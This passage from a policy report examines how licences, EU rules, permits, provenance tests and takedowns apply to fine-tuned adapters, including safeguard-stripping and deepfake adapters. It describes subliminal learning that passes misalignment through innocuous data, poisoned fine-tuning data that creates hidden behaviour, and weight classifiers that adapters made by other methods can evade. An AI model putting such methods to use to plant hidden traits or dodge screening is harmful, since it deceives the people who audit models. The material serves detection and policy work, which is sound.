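Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Chae and colleagues note that open-source licences do not require users to agree to anything, and that US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link the user may not have noticed. A developer can avoid this problem by making people accept the terms before they download, but models with this requirement made up only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

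Even then, the contract may bind only the person who clicked "accept". In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a leading US case on this point, ProCD had compiled a dataset of telephone listings from more than 3,000 directories and sold it on disks with a licence that barred commercial use. A buyer put the listings online for profit. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence against the buyer. It added that the licence would not bind somebody who found a disk in the street. A person who downloads a repackaged model from a redistributor is in much the same position as that finder, unless the redistributor made them accept the original terms.

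The developer also needs a reason to sue. A hobbyist who publishes under a username is hard to find and probably can't pay much in damages. Developers of open-weight models also have few ways to see what people do with the models.

Few makers of adapters would be worth suing, because lawsuits are more attractive when the owner's rights are clear and the defendant is rich. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. The court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

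### Training on a model's answers

The terms for OpenAI's and Google's online services forbid customers to train competing models on the services' answers. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using the models' answers to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, provided that any model improved with those answers and then released has a name beginning with "Llama".

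These bans rest almost entirely on contract. Text written by a machine has no human author, so US copyright probably does not protect it, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights the company has in the answers. A customer who builds a forbidden dataset breaks the agreement and may lose their account, but someone who later downloads the dataset never agreed to those terms.

In 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write the 52,000 training examples for a chatbot called Alpaca. They restricted the dataset to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to develop competing models. But a company that downloaded the dataset from Stanford would have had no contract with OpenAI.

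Courts may not enforce every such contract either. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that copied and sold public posts. X had relied partly on its terms of service, and the judge found that enforcing them would give X something like a private copyright in other people's writing. An AI company that tried to control how people use model answers that copyright doesn't protect might face the same objection.

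The bans are also poorly suited to safety because they depend on whether the new model competes with the company's own. They might cover s1K, whose reasoning Gemini generated, but not a dataset that makes a small hobbyist model threaten its users. A company's separate rules on harmful use might cover the latter, but they are just as weak against people who never agreed to them.

### How often the terms disappear

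Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models and then into about 136,000 code repositories. The table gives the percentage of links in which the later item had the same type of licence as the earlier one.

| Type of licence | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
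| Share-alike (derivatives must keep the same terms) | 3.9% | 1.7% |

Licences written for AI models, including the responsible AI licences, were kept even less often at the last step, by only 0.4% of applications. Overall, the researchers judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and an application violated the model's licence, mostly because an AI-specific licence had been replaced with a permissive one.

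That figure probably overstates how often people break the terms. An application's licence normally covers its own code, so a developer can release that code under MIT while leaving the model under Meta's terms. The researchers note that AI-specific licences commonly still require the application to include the original terms, but a licence label does not show whether the application includes them. When the researchers applied a European Commission compatibility table, which lacks rules for AI-specific licences, the violation rate fell to 3.2%.

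The 2026 follow-up examined 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In chains where every item had a known licence, permissive terms lasted through to the application 95.1% of the time, while each restrictive type did so less than 7% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a responsible AI licence, but 314 of its 321 applications with known licences had dropped its terms. Applications kept AI-specific licences 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the earlier study, but the two samples differ, so this may not be an improvement. Both studies depend on what people declare, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have declared training data.

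Licence terms seem to persist better when one model is made from another. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licence differed in only 15%. But many of the parent models already had permissive licences, with few terms to lose. When licences did change, they usually became less restrictive, and Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache or MIT.

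Even the light conditions of permissive licences often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text that such licences require.

Relabelling a model does not cancel the original owner's rights, but it removes the notice that a contract depends on. The owner may then have to rely on copyright, which may not protect the model.

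### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission addressed this in its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

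Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) treats using more than a third of the original training computation as an indicator of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The table compares these thresholds with the small fine-tuning run of 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations estimated earlier.

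| Base model | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the small run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, using the earlier estimate | 10²³ | about 700,000 |
| Other general-purpose model, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 240,000 |
| Model with systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 24 million |

A single processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic speed for a modern one, would take more than two and a half years to reach the lowest of these thresholds. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $46,000. The law firm Orrick's briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't make clear whether successive modifications count together toward a threshold. This hardly matters for small adapters, since somebody would need to stack hundreds of thousands of them on one model to reach even the lowest threshold.

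The threshold rises with the size of the base model because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and the Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally. As a side effect, the threshold tends to be highest for the most capable models, where an adapter that weakens refusals could do the most harm.

Computation is only an indicator, however. The guidelines' wording leaves room for the European Commission to argue that an adapter which strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk changes that risk significantly, however little compute its training used. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

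A person who modifies an ordinary model and passes the threshold would have fairly light duties, limited to the modification and the data used for it. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and meet the stricter safety duties. These duties fall on the person who uploads the model, not on the site that hosts it. They apply only if that person supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free releases but may leave out hobbyists. A separate instruction dataset is not a model, so publishing one does not make anyone a provider.

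The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork, but not if the licence bars commercial use. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety, so a developer can forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exemption.

A separate rule covers AI systems, the products built on models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its provider. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so the rule could apply to someone who uses an adapter to turn a chatbot into a hiring tool. It would not apply merely because an adapter made the chatbot more willing to give dangerous answers.

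Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU also amended the AI Act that year, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The one-third threshold comes from guidelines, so the Commission could lower it without new legislation. The Commission has said that its approach may change as people use more computation to modify models. To cover a typical small adapter, it would have to lower the threshold by a factor of several hundred thousand.

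### Permits to release or hold a model

A government could instead forbid people to release certain models without a permit. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets out several options, including banning the wide release of some weights, requiring firms to get a permit before receiving them, and making developers widen access in stages. An agency could also review a model's licence terms before release, which would give the state some control over the conditions private developers set.

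According to NTIA, the main argument for such limits is that they would keep dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, from people who would misuse them. Its objections include harm to safety research and the risk that developers would move abroad. It also notes that people make sexual abuse images with open-weight models well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold it uses for powerful models, so a permit rule limited to large models would not cover those models. NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them at that stage. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had gone further in 2023, proposing an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

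These proposals were designed for a small number of large developers. Hugging Face hosted roughly 270,000 adapters in February 2026. If every adapter needed a permit and an agency spent one hour on each, it would need about 150 full-time staff for a year to review them all. New uploads would add to the queue, and properly testing each adapter could take much longer than an hour.

Requiring permits only for harmful artifacts would reduce the number of applications, but producers would have to identify themselves and apply for a permit they probably wouldn't get. 10a Labs counted at least a thousand of these producers, most of them with a single altered model. Most would presumably stop publishing or publish without a permit, so the rule would work mainly through the threat of punishment. Lawmakers often exempt small businesses from burdensome rules, but here such an exemption would cover most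 of the people the rule was meant to reach.

A permit requirement for holding an artifact would also apply to people with private copies, including some who did not know what they had. Somebody could download a merged model for its writing style without realising it contained a banned adapter. Governments require permits to hold explosives and dangerous pathogens, but those take up space and usually come from a limited number of suppliers. Inspectors would have to search private computers to find a 5 MB file.

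Requiring permits for possession would be more practical for unpublished data on dangerous viruses, because few laboratories have this data and many of them already need permits for the viruses themselves.

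## Telling where an artifact came from and what it does

A permit rule or licence term for harmful artifacts is useful only if somebody can recognise the files it covers. Makers can attach records of origin to a file. When those records are missing or may be false, others can test the file itself or the model that uses it.

### Records that travel with a file

Suppose a hospital downloads an adapter that helps a model draft discharge letters and wants to check that it has the right file. The simplest check is a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash of a file that contains only the digit 1 begins 6b86b273, and if someone changes the digit to 2, it begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. So if the adapter's maker publishes its hash and the hospital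 computes the same one, the hospital has an exact copy.

Hashes are a poor way to recognise altered copies, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a completely different hash. The rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B contains about 2.5 million numbers, and changing the last decimal place of one of them changes the hash but not how the adapter behaves.

A matching hash also doesn't show who made the file, because an intruder who replaces the adapter on the maker's page can replace the published hash too. A digital signature solves this problem with two keys, one that the maker keeps private and one that the maker publishes. To sign the adapter, the maker's software computes the adapter's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The hospital's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered the file, the check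 fails.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved those exact bytes. It doesn't show that the adapter is safe, since the maker of a harmful adapter can create a new pair of keys and sign the adapter under a username. The hospital still needs some reason to believe that the key belongs to the maker it trusts. A missing signature proves nothing, because plenty of people publish harmless adapters without signing them, and anyone who copies a signed adapter can leave the signature out.

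Makers can also declare which base model they used. Nobody checks these declarations on Hugging Face, but researchers depend on them. Lambert and Brand used them to estimate that 69% of new models derived from the leading open-weight models in February 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Declarations are probably more reliable for adapters than for full models, because the standard adapter format includes a settings file naming the base model, which software uses to load the right one. But once someone merges the adapter into the base model, that file is no longer needed.

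The fullest record is a list of components, which software companies call a bill of materials. For an AI model, it gives the base model, datasets, licences and known limitations in a machine-readable form. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes tools that write such a list during training, add hashes of the data, and sign the result. Some designs also run the training on secure hardware that produces evidence of what happened. A company could use the list to prove years later which dataset produced an adapter, but the maker of a harmful adapter has no reason to create such a list.

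### How much makers declare

Popular models are better documented than the rest. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of all models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page on which a maker describes a model. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found model cards for 99.6% and an explicit licence for 85%. But Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models named a base model. Some of the others have no base model because their makers trained them from scratch, but that is too expensive to be true of most of them.

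Erfan and colleagues used an open-source tool to generate component lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The table shows how many lists included each kind of information.

| Information | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

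The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. This overstates how complete the lists were, because every list got 20 points for basic fields such as a format name and a serial number. No list included a model's intended use, but it is unlikely that none of the nearly 98,000 models had one on their pages, so the tool probably missed some information there.

Nobody checked whether the declarations were true. A law requiring component lists would probably fill many of the gaps, but an inspector would still need a way to find false declarations.

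### Testing which model a file came from

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its parent. *modelDNA*, a free tool released in July 2026, uses this resemblance to identify a model's parent. It reads 100 to 300 MB of the model's weights, always from the same positions, and compares them with samples from 37 known base models. It also compares several statistics, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer, and combines the results into a probability. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

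This approach works on many repackaged copies that hashes miss. On a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means no relation, a heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool's developers tested it on models whose publishers had documented which parent model each came from. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The result is good, but the test was small. Even if the comparisons were fully independent, a tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would have about a one in three chance of raising no false alarms in 107 comparisons.

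The tool can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers shares none of its weights. A determined person can also rearrange a model's weights so that the model works as before but its weights look different in a direct comparison. *modelDNA* includes one statistic that survives such rearrangement, but its developers don't claim it withstands every attack.

A more basic problem with small artifacts is that if someone merges a harmful adapter into a well-known base model, the tool will probably name the base model correctly but give no sign that the merged model is harmful. In one test, it labelled a fine-tuned Llama 2 model as a compressed copy of Llama 2 because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little.

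An investigator who has the original base model can do better by subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model. For a merged LoRA adapter, what remains is the adapter itself:

W′ − W = (α/r)BA

The investigator can then compare this difference with known harmful adapters. Rounding adds some error, and heavy compression can add enough to hide a small change. *modelDNA* uses a similar subtraction to work out the proportions in which several models were blended to make a new one. For one model whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it recovered 37%, 35% and 29%. It could do this only because it had the right three source models to compare.

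If a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders can't see the weights and have to judge the model's origin from its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers, because unrelated models often give the right answer too. On 40 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its parent 39 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 10 times.

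Across 770 pairs of models, the *Stemma* test detected 87.8% of related pairs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of unrelated ones. It assumes that the company behind the suspect model isn't trying to evade it, for instance by detecting the questions and changing the answers.

Close relatives are also hard to tell apart with tests based on answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that its method could narrow a model's origin to a small group of related models but not reliably identify the exact parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing tests generally for relying on rules of thumb with no statistical guarantee, which matters much more in a lawsuit than in research.

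### Testing whether a dataset was used

The owner of a dataset can prepare for a dispute by hiding a mark in it. For example, the owner could generate 1,000 random strings of letters, add one chosen at random to several records and keep the other 999 secret. If somebody later publishes a suspicious adapter, the owner can load it and measure the probability the model assigns to each string. If the adapter had no contact with the dataset, the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. Few other provenance tests have a false-alarm rate that anyone can calculate in advance.

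The mark also has to survive training. Tan and colleagues' adapters stored random codes after supervised training but not after reinforcement learning, so a mark would probably work best for ordinary instruction tuning. A copier who notices the odd strings can delete them, and one who has an AI model rewrite every record may remove them without noticing. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning often destroys marks placed in a model rather than in a dataset.

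Dataset inference, which the same paper describes, needs no mark. The owner compares how well the suspect model predicts the dataset with how well it predicts similar text that the owner never released. If the model does clearly better on the dataset, it probably trained on that data. The owner must have kept back some examples for this comparison, which is easy with a new dataset but impossible if every example is already public.

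A third approach is to compare the suspect adapter with adapters trained on known datasets. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained two adapters on each of 18 public datasets. Given one adapter from each pair as a reference, a simple classifier matched every remaining adapter to its dataset from the weights alone, and 94% of them from the model's answers. It still succeeded at least 98% of the time after Rane added a third adapter per dataset, usually trained on mostly different examples from that dataset. But the classifier had only 18 datasets to choose from, and one of them was always correct. Investigators would need to train their own reference adapters, which costs little if they have the dataset and know the base model.

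### Working out what an adapter was trained to do

Inspectors often don't know which dataset to suspect, but it would still help them to know its subject. Rane also tested whether a classifier could identify the subject, using 36 rank-16 adapters for one small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The datasets covered medicine, programming, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories. To make the test fair, the classifier had to name each adapter's subject without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

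| What the classifier could examine | Correct subject | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's weights | 42% | 19–64% |
| The model's internal activity | 61% | 42–81% |
| The model's answers | 64% | 42–86% |

The answers came from 200 bland prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", so the adapters evidently affected how the model wrote even about unrelated things. The classifier needed only the text of these answers. Its results from the weights could easily be luck, since the confidence interval includes 20%. Those results also depended on the adapter's size, and the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. The study extracted the weights' overall sizes but not their directions, and Rane thinks the weights probably contain more information than that.

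None of these adapters was harmful, and the five subjects are very different. A safety inspector would need to make much finer distinctions, such as whether a medical adapter was trained on patient leaflets or on research into making viruses more dangerous. Rane expects this to be harder.

Paul tried to predict harm directly from an adapter's weights, using 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning. Others came from training on pairs of answers, with the pairs reversed so that the model learned to prefer either the more harmful answer or the less helpful one. For each adapter, Paul measured the size, shape and direction of the changes in every layer. A classifier trained on 23 adapters made no mistakes in separating the ordinary adapters from the altered ones in a test on 11 others.

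That result is weaker evidence than it looks because Paul trained the ordinary adapters by a different method from the reversed ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the training method rather than the harm. A fairer comparison is between the two kinds of reversed adapter, which differed only in their data. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test included only five of them.

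Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful instructions. Most of this correlation came from the difference between ordinary and altered adapters. The adapters trained to make the model unhelpful scored close to the maximum but raised harmful compliance by only 4 points, so the classifier seems better at detecting unusual training than at detecting danger.

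The classifier also failed completely on adapters made without ordinary training. Paul built ten by measuring a direction in the model's internal activity and writing it directly into the adapter's matrices. The classifier rated all ten as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed pairs. Paul concludes that such a monitor is reliable only for adapters made with the training method it learned from. This failure may exaggerate the problem, because the ten adapters made the model produce gibberish and no attacker would want them. But the classifier could misclassify a working adapter made in some new way just as badly.

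### Why an accurate test gives so many false alarms

Even a much better test would be hard to use on a whole website, because harmful adapters are presumably rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 adapters is harmful, and a test flags 95% of harmful adapters and clears 95% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 adapters, the test would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags would be correct.

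In general, the chance that a flagged adapter is harmful is:

P = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of adapters that are harmful, s is the share of harmful adapters that the test flags, and f is the share of harmless adapters that it flags. When π is tiny, f matters far more than s. For half of its alarms to be correct, the test above could flag only about 1 in 1,000 harmless adapters, instead of 1 in 20.

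A second test can help. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, running it on the 5,090 flagged adapters would leave about 90 harmful and 250 harmless ones flagged, so roughly 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Paul found that the signals in an adapter's weights and in the model's internal activity had little in common, and suggests that tests based on them are unlikely to share blind spots. Nobody has yet measured whether their mistakes are independent.

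The same test is much more useful to an investigator who has good reason to suspect a particular file. If other evidence puts the chance that an adapter is harmful at 50%, a positive result from the 95% test raises it to 95%.

### When reading the data isn't enough

Datasets seem easier to inspect because people can read them. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

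1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Someone could read all 10,000 lists without finding anything about cats. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student trained to imitate those choices sometimes picks up the preference too. Cloud and colleagues also used this method to pass on misalignment. In their experiments, the method did not work when the teacher and student had different base models.

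The effect is unreliable. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's rank, was weak at very low and very high ranks, and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before each conversation. With a rank-32 adapter and the same system prompt as in training, a student model of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers, up from about 9% before training. Without a system prompt, that fell to 13%. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

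This fragility is more reassuring for users than for inspectors, because an inspector who trains a test adapter on a dataset and finds nothing wrong may have used the wrong rank or system prompt. It is also hard to know which trait to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own.

Subliminal learning is one of several reasons to be careful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with little effect in one dataset can create hidden bad behaviour in another. An inspector who approves two datasets separately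 therefore can't be sure they are safe together.

Records of a dataset's origin can help when reading the dataset doesn't reveal a problem. If a signed component list shows which model wrote the dataset, a developer can refuse data from a model they don't know, particularly one built on the same base model as theirs.

### Who benefits

Careful users gain the most from provenance, with the least effort. The hospital in the earlier example can load only adapters signed by makers it knows, even if no one else follows that rule. It loses little by missing some good unsigned adapters.

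Investigators usually start with a suspect, which makes their work easier. They can subtract the base model, train reference adapters and run several tests on one file. Such evidence may still not settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying it, and the group's analysis went offline. According to *modelDNA*, people argued for days about what 0.927 meant until somebody showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

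Courts can use the same evidence if experts on both sides can repeat the test and know how often it is wrong. A developer suing over a breach of licence terms could use it to show that the defendant's model was derived from the developer's, and support the claim with download records or emails. A random mark in a dataset would be especially useful, because the dataset's owner can tell the judge the exact odds of a match occurring by chance.

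Provenance is much less useful for searching large collections of mostly harmless files, as when a website decides what to remove or a fine-tuning service screens its customers' data. It does even less to stop a determined copier, who can discard the signature, merge the adapter into a base model and upload the result under a new name. If that copy is too easy to recognise, the copier can train a new adapter on a rewritten version of the dataset. Investigators might eventually prove where the new adapter came from, but it will work without any record of its origin.

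## Removing files and punishing makers and holders

Hosting sites can delete an adapter, and courts can punish its supplier, without tracing the adapter's full history. Site rules and laws already cover some adapters for image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. An adapter can enable such a model to reproduce one person's face, so anyone who downloads it can make deepfakes, or realistic fake pictures, of that person. Many of these pictures are sexual, and nearly all of the people depicted are women.

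### How many deepfake adapters people shared

The best count comes from an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). *Deepfakes on Demand* collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Almost all of these models were meant to produce lifelike pictures of a particular person. There were 34,439 of them by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Their makers had tagged 80% as LoRAs.

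Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, using the names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the roughly 2,080 made to depict a real person, 96% depicted women and about 90% were hosted on Civitai. Most of the women in the hundred most-downloaded "Celebrity" models were actors or musicians, but the wider collection included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

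For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't run any of the models, so they could not measure how many sexual images people made with them. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 77 models "nude", but the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid such tags. One person can download many models, so the 14.9 million downloads represent far fewer users.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a new model can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. Even so, only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half of them had shared just one, while a single account had shared 975.

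### What the sites forbade

Before May 2025, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them. A maker could comply by putting only innocent sample pictures on the model's page. Hugging Face's stricter rule banned publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented in it, yet the site hosted nearly 200 deepfake models. None of the model pages that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent.

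Hugging Face generally waits for users to report a model, and it has not always treated similar models alike. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes how the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up models that imitated the American president's.

Civitai enforced its rule about children much more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models tuned to make child sexual abuse images and removing 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site that were designed to make lifelike pictures of minors. A large host can evidently keep a category of adapter off its public pages if it checks uploads instead of waiting for complaints.

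Sites can also restrict who gets a file. Hugging Face lets uploaders approve each user before a download. This leaves a record of who has the file, but an approved user can still post it elsewhere. Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 rather than comply with the country's Online Safety Act, whose requirements include age checks. Visitors can get round such a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

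### The payment companies and Civitai

Civitai changed its rule on real people in 2025, when it was about to lose its income. Earlier that year, under pressure from payment processors, it had stopped makers from earning money on content showing real people and had made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor was not satisfied and cut off card payments on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same day, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing both the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

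The payment companies had power over Civitai but very little over the makers. All the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, so most makers were not doing it for the money.

Many of the files survived. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before deleting their models, and users had already begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service. Hundreds of members copied removed models to Hugging Face, some with a program that moved them in batches. 404 Media reported on the copies in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

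Five thousand is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months before the ban. So most of the models had not reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked, although some were probably on other sites. The average model had been downloaded more than 400 times, so private copies of nearly every popular one must exist. The ban seems to have made the collection much smaller and harder to find without destroying it.

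### Language models without safeguards

Hosts have more trouble finding harmful language models, because a model's name and sample output may not show that it is harmful. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing one takes at least 10 minutes, so one computer would need more than 13 years just to install them all.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a way to search that takes less work. They built a graph linking 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets. Using 1,218 models and 171 datasets they had already labelled, they trained software to predict which of the others lacked safeguards. For example, a model probably lacks safeguards if its page names a parent without safeguards and a dataset of harmful answers.

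The software identified 11,598 such models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed every one, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. Not all of them had their safeguards removed. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an ordinary base model that never had any, so the total isn't comparable with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 deliberately altered originals.

A third of the 11,598 had also spread to five other hosting platforms, so removing them from Hugging Face alone would miss many copies. A host could use this method to choose which models to test first. Makers could defeat it by not declaring the parent or the dataset, which many already leave out for innocent reasons.

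### The UK offences

The UK has gone beyond removing files and made some adapters themselves illegal. Child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, were already illegal there, but models tuned to produce them were not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet mentions a web page that linked to models for generating images of 128 named victims of abuse.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating such images or helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so an adapter of a few megabytes qualifies.

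The prosecution has to prove what the file was made for, but not that a holder or supplier knew what it was. Holders and suppliers have a defence if they prove that they did not know and had no cause to suspect. Someone who received the file without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

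A second offence covers tools for making fake intimate images of people without their consent. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. In October 2026, the Home Office issued police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

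| | Tools for child abuse images | Tools for fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting | Crime | Crime |
| Supplying or offering | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing | Crime | Not covered |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Ministers in London decide when the first offence starts in England and Wales, while section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves the date to the devolved authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A separate offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to, has applied since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Under these provisions, it is therefore a crime to use a deepfake adapter of an adult to make a sexual picture without consent, but not to only keep the adapter.

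Under both tool offences, a site that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. But ignoring a convincing report could be a crime, so a victim who sends one has more leverage than a victim who can only complain that the file breaks the site's own rules. The Act's 48-hour removal duty, described in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), applies to intimate images, not the tools that make them.

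### Why purpose works better than computation here

Training a deepfake adapter for fifteen minutes on one graphics card takes about as little computation as the small fine-tuning run described earlier, so the adapter falls far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every harmless adapter.

A definition based on purpose separates the two. It applies to files of any size or format, and it covers exact copies, remade adapters, and tools made without any training.

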